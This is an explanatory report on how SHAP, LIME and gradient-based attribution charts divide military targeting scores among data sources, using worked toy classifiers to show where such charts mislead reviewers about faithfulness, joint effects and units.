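# Feature Attribution Breakdowns of Targeting Scores and Their Faithfulness

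## What a contribution breakdown shows and what a reviewer needs to know

A feature attribution breakdown divides one output of a machine-learning model among the inputs that produced it. Lenders in the United States must give applicants reasons for refusing them credit, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposal to choose those reasons with such a breakdown. The technique also applies to software that armies and intelligence services use to estimate whether a person belongs to an armed group. The software gives each person a number, called the targeting score, and the breakdown divides that score among sources of information such as phone records, social media and location data. An analyst, officer or legal adviser (the reviewer) must then accept or reject the score, and accepting a wrong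 one can kill a civilian. Whether the reviewer can use the breakdown as a list of reasons depends on how the software produces the score and what the reviewer wants to know.

### How many features become one score

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, in this setting members of an armed group and everybody else. Its inputs are called features, such as how many calls a person made to a listed phone, how often he changed phones this year, and what share of his online contacts are known members. A single source such as phone records can supply dozens of features. A training program, rather than a person, sets the rule that combines them. Engineers give it the records of people they already believe are members, along with records of the wider population, and it adjusts the rule until the supposed members tend to score high and the rest low. The resulting rule can rely on weak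 evidence. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), repeatedly changing phones or addresses may be enough to raise a person's rating in Lavender, the tool the Israeli military uses to rate residents of Gaza.

Weak indicators can still add up to strong evidence. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, works through an imaginary case with ten features. A person who shows one of the ten is only slightly more likely to be a member than a person who shows none, while a person who shows all ten is a member with a probability of 90%. With nine, the figure might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing. Other features lower the probability. In a variant of the example, nine incriminating features give 90%, and learning that the person is a woman cuts this to 0.1%. "Female" therefore has no fixed weight in that classifier, which makes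 it harder to say how much the feature counted. It lowers the probability by almost 90 percentage points for someone with nine incriminating features, but by almost nothing for someone with none, whose probability was already low.

Somebody must also choose the threshold, the score at which a person counts as a suspect. Wolf shows the effect of moving it. Suppose 99% of the people who fit the full profile are members, but only half of all members fit it. If commanders act only on a full match, one flagged person in a hundred is a civilian and half the members go unnoticed. If they accept a 90% match, they find more members but also flag more civilians. The threshold reflects a preference between missing members and flagging civilians, not any one person's conduct. If it drops from 7 to 6.5, a man with a score of 6.8 becomes a suspect, but the breakdown of his score stays the same.

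Some classifiers come with reasons for their predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites a list of three if-then rules, using only age and number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program widely used in American courts. Anyone can read the three rules and see which one applied. COMPAS is a black box, which Rudin defines as a model that is either secret or too complicated for a human to comprehend. Military systems can easily be both. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that a neural network may perform millions of operations to reach one prediction, and that a person who somehow followed them all would still not find anything resembling human reasoning. Large collections of decision trees pose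 a smaller version of the same problem, because nobody reads five hundred trees even if each one is readable. An engineer with full access can print every number inside such a model, but those numbers are not reasons, so if the reviewer wants reasons, somebody has to construct them afterwards.

### A score of seven and three minutes to check it

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional online interactive made in 2026 by the casualty monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, clearly shows what information a reviewer might have. Both organizations are critics of military AI, and the AI Now Institute presents the project as a picture of militaries "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". Because the interactive is fiction made by critics, it is not evidence of what any army does.

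In the story, two neighbouring countries are at war. A phone enters a disused community centre that one side is watching and sends a text that, in machine translation, includes the words "launching soon". Registration data link the phone to a thirty-year-old man called Christo. A scoring system rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the Opposing Army, and classes anyone who scores seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence. Software has classified two of Christo's Facebook posts as potentially endorsing the Opposing Army. About 20% of his Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to it, and he called members six times in two weeks. Cameras tracked him near one of its main bases three times. The analyst skips the remaining evidence and confirms the rating.

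The fictional system only logs the evidence. Suppose that it also drew a contribution chart, a bar chart of how much each source added to the score. With invented numbers, Christo's might look like this:

| Row of the chart | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value: average score of a reference group | | 2.1 |
| Contacts and calls | +2.6 | 4.7 |
| Location data | +1.4 | 6.1 |
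| Social media posts | +1.2 | 7.3 |
| Everything else | −0.3 | 7.0 |

The layout follows a common design from SHAP, a free software package whose documentation page *waterfall plot* explains how to read the chart. The chart starts from the model's average output over a set of reference cases. Each bar then moves the running total up (red) or down (blue), ending at the model's output for this person. Each bar's value is called an attribution. The attributions always sum to the person's score minus the starting value, which is called the adding-up property in this report. SHAP sorts the bars by size and groups the smallest together if there are too many to show.

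A reviewer needs to know a chart's units, because bars of equal length on two people's charts can represent very different changes in probability. For some common classifiers, SHAP's default unit is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds (the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no"). On that scale, a bar of one unit raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

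In SHAP's own demonstration, a model predicts whether American adults in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance, though on its face extra money should not do that. The documentation calls the result interesting and adds that explaining it "would require a deeper dive into the data". The bar can be correct about the model without explaining why the model behaves that way.

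### Four questions in one

An analyst looking at the chart will want to know why Christo has a seven. That can mean at least four things.

A contribution breakdown shows which inputs moved a person's score relative to a comparison group, though people easily forget the comparison. The bars measure the distance from a starting value, which is set by some group, such as all residents of the country, men of thirty in the same town, or people whom analysts have already cleared. Six calls to soldiers in two weeks look striking next to the national average, but they may be unremarkable in a town from which the Opposing Army launches attacks, when compared with the calls of people who sell it bread and fix its cars.

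The analyst may also want to know what the score would be if one source were wrong, for example if the cameras followed another man with a similar walk. Subtracting the location bar gives 5.6, well under the threshold, but that is the right answer only if the bar's length equals the drop in the score when the source is removed. Wolf's example, where one feature's effect depends on all the others, is a reason not to assume this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on how language models explain their own answers, tests an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model does with similar inputs. By that test, the breakdown should help the analyst predict Christo's score without the three camera sightings.

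A reviewer also needs to know whether the information is true and whether its sources are independent of one another. The classifier computes a score from whatever it receives, and much of what it receives about Christo is the output of other programs, which translated his posts, judged their sympathies and recognised him on camera. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, criticised such systems in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview of August 2026, as chains of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another. Clerical errors matter too. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all forms contain a mistake. A chart drawn from a faulty form looks as neat as one drawn from a correct form. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026)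 warns that unreliable inferences may be invisible at the point of use. The sources may also overlap. Christo's Instagram followers, his Facebook connections, the soldiers who liked his posts and the people he rang could all be the same few school friends, in which case the evidence would amount to one fact listed under several headings.

Finally, the analyst may be asking whether the facts make Christo a lawful target. Wolf separates the features that decide this in law from proxy features, which tend to accompany them. Carrying munitions for an armed group can make a person a lawful target, but changing phones cannot, however well it correlates with carrying munitions. A uniform is also a proxy, though an unusually good one. The law requires more than a correlation. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify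 a target, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, breaks that duty into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the person's legal status, and confirming that the person under attack is the one the evidence is about. Sari writes about weapons that select their own targets, but the duty applies to anyone who plans an attack.

States disagree on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. In Sari's survey, Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. A score of seven out of ten does not correspond to any of these standards, and it cannot be read as a 70% probability unless somebody has checked how many people with that score turned out to be members.

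### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Wolf doubts that a reviewer could retrace how a system arrived at a classification, especially under time pressure. More realistically, the reviewer looks at the proposed target and some of the data and asks, "Does this look right?" A contribution chart is an obvious aid for that, but it can look right without accurately describing the model.

The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language software whose terms have spread well beyond that field. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A contribution chart is faithful to the degree that its attributions match what the classifier computes for the person being scored.

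Rudin gives an example of an explanation that is believable but false. Most programs that predict rearrest use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. In American data, both are correlated with race, so an analyst who fits a second, simpler model to the program's outputs can conclude that the program predicted a man's arrest because he is black. This explanation reproduces the predictions fairly well, and many readers would believe it, but it is false as an account of the computation. The same thing could happen with a targeting score. Suppose a classifier relies on the neighbourhood where a phone is located overnight, while the chart shows a tall bar for calls to known members, many of whom live there. A reviewer would accept the calls as a reason for the score but might well have objected to the use of the neighbourhood.

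Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning, and suggest that this may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot detect the problem by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Better decisions do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that the user's aim is to understand how a decision came about, not to be persuaded that it is correct.

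Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and the black box would be superfluous. This is a good reason not to expect a perfect explanation, but it doesn't show that a contribution chart must be wrong. A chart describes only one person's score, so it can leave out nearly everything about the model without being false. Jacovi and Goldberg more usefully conclude that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that we should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

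The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because researchers must rely on proxies that may capture different aspects of it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these tests can be illustrated with Christo's score. Suppose his calls alone, or his online contacts alone, would be enough for a seven, and an explanation names only the calls. The first test keeps the calls and deletes everything else. The score stays at seven, so the explanation passes. The second test deletes only the calls. The score again stays at seven, so the explanation fails. Neither test is mistaken, because the first checks whether the calls were enough and the second checks whether they were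 needed.

Stability is the degree to which attributions stay the same when only incidental things change, such as a random seed, a retraining on the same data or a trivial alteration of the input. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, lists stability checks among the tests of faithfulness. This relies on a doubtful assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that two models that make the same predictions must be using the same reasoning, so an explanation that differs between them must be wrong. Training a model twice can produce classifiers that both give Christo a seven, one because of his calls and the other because of his movements, and faithful charts should then differ. The reviewer would still have a problem, because the reason shown would depend on which copy of the model the engineers happened to install. Stability also doesn't prove faithfulness, since a chart that showed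 the same five bars for every resident of the town would be perfectly stable.

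## How SHAP, LIME and gradient methods compute the bars

Three families of methods produce most contribution charts, and a classifier small enough to work out by hand makes them easy to compare. Suppose it has three sources with one yes/no feature each. C is 1 if a man has phoned a listed number, V is 1 if his phone has turned up at a site the army watches, and G is 1 if he belongs to a chat group that known members use. One formula rates everybody, and anyone who scores 60 or more becomes a suspect:

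score = 10 + 10C + 5V + 50CV + 5G

The term 50CV is a bonus of 50 points for people who have both C and V. A training program could easily arrive at such a rule. Plenty of people phone a member (his cousins, his dentist) and plenty pass a watched site, but few do both. Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of people:

| Present in the person's record | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| G | 15 |
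| V | 15 |
| C | 20 |
| V and G | 20 |
| C and G | 25 |
| C and V | 75 |
| C, V and G | 80 |

The man under review has all three features and scores 80. The reference person has none of them and scores 10, so the chart has to account for a difference of 70 points. Of these, 10 come from C alone, 5 from V alone and 5 from G alone. The other 50 come from the combination of C and V, which has no bar of its own.

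That gap belongs to the format, not to any one method. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, showed that six existing methods describe a score in the same way, as a starting value plus a fixed amount for each source that is present:

explanation = φ₀ + φ_C × C + φ_V × V + φ_G × G

The three numbers after the starting value are the bars. Every method of this kind has to divide the 50 points among the bars, but different methods divide them differently.

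### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing money that players earn jointly. SHAP treats the sources as the players and the points above the reference as the money. If the sources are added one at a time, each source's bar is the average number of points it adds across all possible orders. C adds 10 points if it comes before V and 60 if it comes after, because it then completes the pair. C comes before V in three of the six orders, so its average is 35. V adds 5 points if it comes before C and 55 if it comes after, which averages 30, and G always adds 5. The bars are 35, 30 and 5, and they sum to 70.

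For source i out of n sources, the general formula is:

φᵢ = sum over all S of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S runs through every set of the sources other than i, s is the number of sources in S, and v(S) is the score when only the sources in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in S arrive before i. C has four such sets: the empty set and the pair V and G, with a weight of 1/3 each, and V alone and G alone, with 1/6 each. C's bar is therefore 10/3 + 60/3 + 60/6 + 10/6, which is 35 again.

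The argument for averaging over imaginary arrivals is that no other division meets four conditions, or axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), sets them out. The bars must sum to the whole amount. Two sources that make the same difference in every combination must get equal bars. A source that never makes a difference must get zero. If one score is the sum of two others, its bars must be the sums of their bars.

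The proof splits the score into pieces, each of which counts only when certain sources are all present. Any score built from yes/no features can be split this way, and the example is already written in this form. In the piece 10C, V and G make no difference and get nothing, so C gets all 10 points. In the piece 50CV, G gets nothing, and C and V make the same difference, so each gets 25. Each piece can be divided in only one way, so the totals must be 35 for C, 30 for V and 5 for G.

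Only the condition about equal bars decides how to split the bonus, and it is a rule of fairness, not a measurement. C and V get 25 points each because the bonus disappears if either is missing. The split does not depend on the quality of the evidence, so it would be the same if C rested on forty recorded calls and V on one doubtful location fix.

People seem to find an equal split natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 online workers a small decision tree in which a patient's risk of disease rises from 20 to 80 if he has both a fever and a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was 30 points each. This is modest evidence of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. It has no bearing on faithfulness, because nothing in the tree determines how the 60 points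 should be divided.

Lundberg and Lee reach the same division from slightly different conditions. The important one is consistency, which means that if engineers change a model so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its bar must not shrink. Some older methods fail this test. One, which Lundberg and colleagues call the Saabas method after its inventor, follows a path down a decision tree and credits each feature with the change in the average outcome at its fork, so in effect it considers only one order of arrival. When Lundberg and colleagues altered the fever-and-cough tree so that a cough alone also raised the risk, the Saabas method gave fever the larger share, although cough now mattered more.

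Using the formula requires two practical decisions. The first is how to compute v(S), the score with some sources absent. A classifier usually cannot run with blanks in its input, so the software has to fill them. In the example, it uses the reference's zeros. With a reference group, it typically combines the man's known features with the remaining features of each group member and averages the scores. Some of these combinations may describe impossible people, such as a man who spends every night in one town and makes all his calls from another. The alternative is to average only over people who resemble the man in the known features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values this way, then simplify the computation by assuming that features are independent. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches give the same results only if the features are independent, and researchers disagree about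 which is better.

The other decision is what counts as a player. A chart with one bar per data source usually requires grouping features. Suppose a score rises by 60 points only if a man has called a listed phone, has called it at night, and has been to a watched site. With the three features as players, each gets 20, so phone records get 40 and location data gets 20. With the two sources as players, each gets 30. Both charts describe the same classifier and the same man, and the bars in each sum to 60. Phone records get a longer bar in the first chart only because engineers split them into two features.

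### How software obtains Shapley values from a real classifier

The formula requires eight runs of the classifier for three sources. The number of runs doubles with each added feature, exceeds a million at twenty features, and soon becomes impractical. SHAP's two best-known shortcuts are KernelSHAP, which works with any classifier, and TreeSHAP, which works with decision trees.

Lundberg and Lee found that Shapley values are also the answer to a problem in line fitting. KernelSHAP switches sources on and off, records the score of each combination, and looks for the starting value and the bars that reproduce those scores as closely as possible. Each combination gets this weight, where n is the number of sources and k the number switched on:

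weight = (n − 1) / [(number of ways to choose k out of n) × k × (n − k)]

The weight is infinite when all the sources are off or all are on, so the fit must be exact in those two cases. The starting value must therefore equal the reference's score of 10, and the bars must add up to the 70 points between that and the man's score of 80. With three sources, the six combinations in between each have a weight of 1/3, and least squares gives the same bars as before, 35, 30 and 5.

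The formula does not fit the classifier especially well. For a person with C alone, it gives 10 + 35 = 45, while the classifier gives 20. It misses by 25 points in four of the six combinations in between. No choice of bars could match all eight scores, because the formula has no joint term to reproduce the joint bonus.

When there are too many combinations of features to try them all, KernelSHAP tries a random sample. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used this method to explain the predictions of a twelve-feature income model. Each explanation used 1,500 combinations, replaced the left-out features with values from 40 reference people, and took about two and a half seconds. Because the sample is random, a second run on the same person gives slightly different bars.

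TreeSHAP avoids the sampling. A decision tree sends a person left or right at each fork according to one feature, and the leaf he reaches holds a number. To find the score with only some features known, one follows the person's own branch where the fork's feature is known, and both branches where it is unknown, weighting them by the number of training records that went each way. Doing this separately for every set of known features would take as long as before. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and keeps a running tally, for each size of set, of the proportion of sets that would reach the current fork. It tracks the sizes because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on them. At each leaf, the program uses the tally to work out how much of the leaf's number to credit to each feature. The fourth axiom then allows it to add up the results of hundreds of trees.

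Lundberg and colleagues report that this took 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features, which is fast enough even for an analyst with three minutes per case. The bars are exact Shapley values for the chosen way of filling in blanks. The version just described uses the training records in place of an explicitly chosen reference, so the starting value depends on how many supposed members the engineers included in those records. A second version of TreeSHAP uses a reference group that the user supplies. The two versions give different bars when features are correlated, as calls to members and visits to their neighbourhood surely are.

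### LIME

LIME was published a year before SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, name terrorism detection and medical diagnosis as tasks where acting on a prediction "on blind faith" could be catastrophic. LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may be nearly linear around a single case, and that people can understand a linear model.

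The program makes thousands of altered copies of the person's record, with some features changed or missing, and runs the classifier on each. It then gives every copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original, and fits a line to the weighted scores. Formally, it looks for the line g that minimises:

sum over copies z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for the copy, and Ω is a penalty that limits the number of bars. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the kernel width. When σ is small, only near-identical copies count, but as σ grows, nearly all copies come to count equally.

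An idealised version of the fit shows how the width affects the example. Suppose each source is present in a copy independently of the others and, after weighting, each is present in a share p of the copies. The bar for C is then the average score of copies with C minus the average score of copies without it. All copies with C gain 10 points, and the share p of them that also have V gain another 50. C's bar is therefore 10 + 50p, V's is 5 + 50p, and G's is 5.

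At p = 0.5 the bars are 35, 30 and 5. For the same man, record and classifier, a narrower kernel with p = 0.9 gives 55, 50 and 5, which sum to 110. In a narrow neighbourhood almost every copy still has V, so adding C nearly always adds the whole 50-point bonus, and vice versa. LIME therefore counts most of the bonus twice and offsets this in the starting value, which is 10 − 50p². At p = 0.9 that is −30.5, a score nobody can have. LIME's charts normally leave out the starting value, so a reader has no way to notice the double counting.

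LIME matches SHAP at p = 0.5 in this example because no more than two sources interact. If a classifier gave 60 points only to people with all three sources, SHAP's bars would be 20 each and LIME's would be 15. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb and do not produce Shapley values, so its bars can fail to add up, fail the consistency test, or both.

The idealised fit treats features as independent, and the software does nearly the same. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed LIME's default program for tabular data. They found that it varies each feature separately, even if the features are strongly correlated in the training data, and that its weights are a product of one factor per feature. They proved that with enough copies the bars settle at values that can be calculated in advance. Some of their results favour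 LIME. If the classifier is linear, the bars are proportional to its coefficients, and a feature that the classifier ignores gets a bar of zero, apart from sampling noise.

The sign of a bar can depend on the width, which LIME sets by default from the number of features alone. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) say in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that they know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their experiments, the word "came" in a document counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2, and the default was 0.25. A small change to the targeting formula shows how this can happen. If C added 10 points alone but the pair C and V subtracted 30, C's bar would be 10 − 30p, which is positive when p is below one third and negative above it. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier theoretical paper on LIME, advises against making too much of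 the size of the coefficients, but a bar chart shows little else.

Rare traits cause another problem, and incriminating traits ought to be rare. As Patel notes, LIME draws new values for a yes/no or other categorical trait according to how often each value occurs in the training data. Suppose one person in fifty has C, one in fifty has V and one in fifty has G. Of 5,000 altered copies, about two will have both C and V. At the default width, p is then below 0.03 and the bars are roughly 11, 6 and 5. The fitted line gives the man about 33 points, although the classifier gives him 80, and the chart shows almost none of the bonus that made him a suspect.

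Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw that a line might fit badly, so they proposed measuring the fit and showing the result to the user. Here the warning would be weak. The line would still account for about three quarters of the variation among the weighted copies, because hardly any of them resemble the man in the one respect that matters.

### Gradients

Another approach, available for neural networks, uses gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Neural network software already computes gradients for training, and it can compute them for all the inputs in one backward pass. The method does not suit decision trees, because their output changes in steps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

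Taking gradients in the example requires treating C, V and G as quantities that can take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient for C is 10 + 50V, which is 60 for the man under review. For V it is 5 + 50C, or 55, and for G it is 5. A display of such gradients, often without their signs, is called a saliency map. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. All the man's inputs are 1, so gradient times input also gives 60, 55 and 5. These sum to 120, which is 50 more than there is to explain, because the method counts the whole bonus twice, once for C and once for V. LIME's bars also approach 60, 55 and 5 as p approaches 1. Sarpong and Commey state that gradient times input adds up only if the model is linear.

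A plain gradient can miss an effect entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise. Similarly, a targeting classifier might add 10 points for each call to a listed phone, up to five calls. If a man made six calls, one more or one fewer would not change his score. The gradient is therefore zero and his chart has no bar for calls, although they added 50 points to his score.

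Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is integrated gradients. Instead of the gradient at the man's own record, it uses the average gradient along a straight line from the reference to the man, multiplied by the distance he lies from the reference on that input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at [x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Here x is the man's record, x′ is the reference, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the man. In the example, all three inputs equal α along the line between them. The gradient for C is 10 + 50α, which averages 35. The gradient for V is 5 + 50α, which averages 30, and the gradient for G is always 5. The bars sum to 70, the full rise in the score from 10 to 80, because the change in the score at each small step along the line is the sum of the changes due to the separate inputs.

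In practice, the program adds up a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to keep the error within 5%, and they advise developers to check that the bars add up to nearly the right total. In the example, their approximation gives a total of 72.5 with 20 steps, but with a single step it is the same as gradient times input and gives the wrong total of 120.

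Like SHAP, integrated gradients has a uniqueness proof. Among methods that follow a single path from the reference to the person, it is the only one that always gives equal bars to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. Its results match SHAP's here because the formula consists of products of yes/no inputs, and both methods divide a product equally. The two methods disagree in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the score is the smaller of two inputs, the reference is 0 for both, and the person has 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, since it is always the smaller one along the line. Shapley's method gives each input half. Both sets of bars add up to the change in score, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

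The straight line also passes through people who cannot exist, such as someone who is 40% a member of a chat group. If a programmer replaces 50CV in the formula with 50C²V, nobody's score changes, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, and SHAP's bars stay the same. But the formula now gives different results for fractions, so integrated gradients changes the bars for C and V from 35 and 30 to about 43 and 22. For yes/no features, the chart therefore depends partly on the network's outputs for inputs it will never receive. This objection is weaker for features that really are continuous, such as the distance between a phone and a base.

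### The adding-up property

The same score of 80 has now produced these bars:

| Method | C | V | G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 35 | 30 | 5 | 70 |
| Integrated gradients | 35 | 30 | 5 | 70 |
| LIME, p = 0.5 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 70 |
| LIME, p = 0.9 | 55 | 50 | 5 | 110 |
| Gradient times input | 60 | 55 | 5 | 120 |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and integrated gradients have the adding-up property for any model, person and reference. LIME had it at p = 0.5 only by coincidence.

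The property gives the bars a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes it as the basis for interpreting their size and sign. SHAP's bar of 35 accounts for 35 of the 70 points between the reference's score and the man's. Gradient times input gives 60, which doesn't correspond to any particular quantity. Patel faced the same mismatch when comparing SHAP with LIME on the income model. SHAP's bars were in units of probability and LIME's were slopes, so Patel could compare only their relative sizes.

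But adding up is a weak test, because bars can have the right total and still credit the wrong sources. Bars of 70, 0 and 0 would pass it, and so would 0, 0 and 70, which would credit the chat group with everything.

### Log-odds, probabilities and ratings

It also holds only on the scale the software used to compute the bars. Many classifiers add up their evidence in log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. Suppose the example's scores are probabilities in percent. The reference's 10% is −2.20 in log-odds and the man's 80% is +1.39, a difference of 3.58. The SHAP values for the log-odds are 1.77 for C, 1.45 for V and 0.36 for G, which add up to that difference.

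The number of percentage points each of these bars adds depends on where the other bars have already brought the total, because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Starting at the reference's 10%, C's bar alone raises the probability by 29.5 points, V's by 22.2 and G's by 3.7, for a sum of 55.4. Starting at the man's 80% and subtracting each bar on its own, the losses are 39.5, 31.7 and 6.3, for a sum of 77.5. The true difference between the two probabilities is 70 points.

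Converting log-odds to probability can create joint effects in a classifier that has none on the log-odds scale. For example, suppose two sources each add 2 units of log-odds, whatever else is present, and the reference is −4, which is a probability of 1.8%. Either source alone raises the probability by about 10 percentage points, but both together raise it by 48. More than half of that increase is a joint effect that has to be divided between the sources.

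A supplier who wants the chart to match the displayed score might stretch the log-odds bars until they sum to 70. That gives 34.6, 28.4 and 7.0, but the attributions for the probability are 35, 30 and 5. The sound method is to compute the bars for the displayed score from the start, as Patel did by applying KernelSHAP directly to probabilities. Doing this with TreeSHAP requires more than relabelling the bars. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) applies TreeSHAP to a typical commercial model, built with the XGBoost package, that predicts whether a bank's customers will open a savings deposit. In such a model the sum of the trees is a log-odds, and the fourth axiom, on which TreeSHAP's shortcut depends, applies to that sum and not to the probability computed from it.

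A rating from 1 to 100 may involve another conversion. If the supplier ranks the population, so that 80 means "higher than 80% of residents", a man's rating can rise because other people's scores fell. Dividing his log-odds among his own phone records, location data and chats cannot explain that rise.

The threshold also converts the score, to 1 for a suspect and 0 for anybody else. In the example, only people with both C and V reach 60, so the SHAP values for the man's status as a suspect are 0.5 for C, 0.5 for V and 0 for G. A chart of his score shows a bar for the chat group, but the group has no effect on whether anyone becomes a suspect.

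## What mathematical results say the bars can and cannot show

A reviewer who sees a bar of 35 beside phone contact will most likely conclude that if the phone records are wrong, the man's score should be 35 points lower. In the running example, that would make it 45. The formula, 10 + 10C + 5V + 50CV + 5G, gives the real answer:

| Source removed | Score the bars suggest | Score the classifier gives |
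|---|---|---|
| Phone contact (C) | 45 | 20 |
| Site visits (V) | 50 | 25 |
| Chat group (G) | 75 | 75 |
| C and V together | 15 | 15 |

Without phone contact the man scores 20, and without the site visits he scores 25. These scores and the ones the reviewer would infer from the bars are all below the threshold of 60, so the reviewer would be right about the man's status but wrong about the numbers. With a threshold of 40, the reviewer would be wrong about his status too. The chart would suggest that the man remains a suspect without the phone records, but his actual score of 20 would be well below the threshold.

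The gap comes from the 50-point bonus for having both C and V. SHAP credits half of the bonus to each source, but removing either one lowers a man's score by all 50 points. If the bonus required five sources together, each bar would contain a fifth of it, and removing any one source would remove all of it. The bars correctly show the effect of removing G, which has no joint effect with any other source. They also correctly show the effect of removing C and V together, because the two bars combined contain the whole bonus.

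Sources that duplicate each other produce the opposite error. Suppose the classifier starts at 10 and adds 70 points for anyone who has C or V or both. A man with both scores 80, and each of the two bars is 35. A reviewer who distrusts the phone records would subtract 35 and clear him at 45, although the classifier would still give him 80 because of the site visits. The bars therefore understate or overstate the effect of removing a source, depending on whether the sources reinforce or duplicate each other, which the chart does not show.

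### The same bar for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for features that take many values, such as counts, hours and distances, a bar does not reliably show even the direction in which a source pushes the score. Their theorem covers every method that has the adding-up property and is linear. Linear here means that if a score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's bar depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet these conditions.

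Suppose a classifier has a single feature, the number of hours a phone spent near a watched site last month. The man under review has 20 hours and a score of 60, and between 15 and 25 hours the score rises by one point per hour. With only one feature, the adding-up property means the bar must equal his score minus the average score of the reference group. If that average is 20, his bar is +40. If engineers then change how the classifier scores people outside the 15-to-25-hour range, so that the average becomes 80, his bar becomes −20, even though the classifier scores everyone within that range as before. Another classifier might also give him 60 but subtract a point for each extra hour. If its average is 20, his bar is again +40. A bar of +40 is therefore compatible with a score that rises with extra hours and with one that falls.

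The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the man and any bar length, some classifier has both. Two classifiers can therefore produce the same bar but differ in the behaviour a reviewer cares about, and he cannot tell them apart from the bar alone.

The theorem applies only if the feature takes a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few, so it covers call counts and distances but not the yes/no features C, V and G. Some of the reference group must also lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and the type of classifier must be flexible enough to represent functions made of straight-line pieces, as neural networks of moderate size are.

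"No better than random guessing" describes the worst case here. Any rule for reading the bar, such as "a tall positive bar means that more hours would raise the score", has a lowest rate of right answers across classifiers whose score rises with more hours, and another across those whose score falls. Under the theorem, these two rates can't add up to more than 100%, which a coin toss already achieves with 50% for each. This doesn't show that a reader of real charts is right only half the time, because training programs may rarely produce the awkward classifiers used in the proof.

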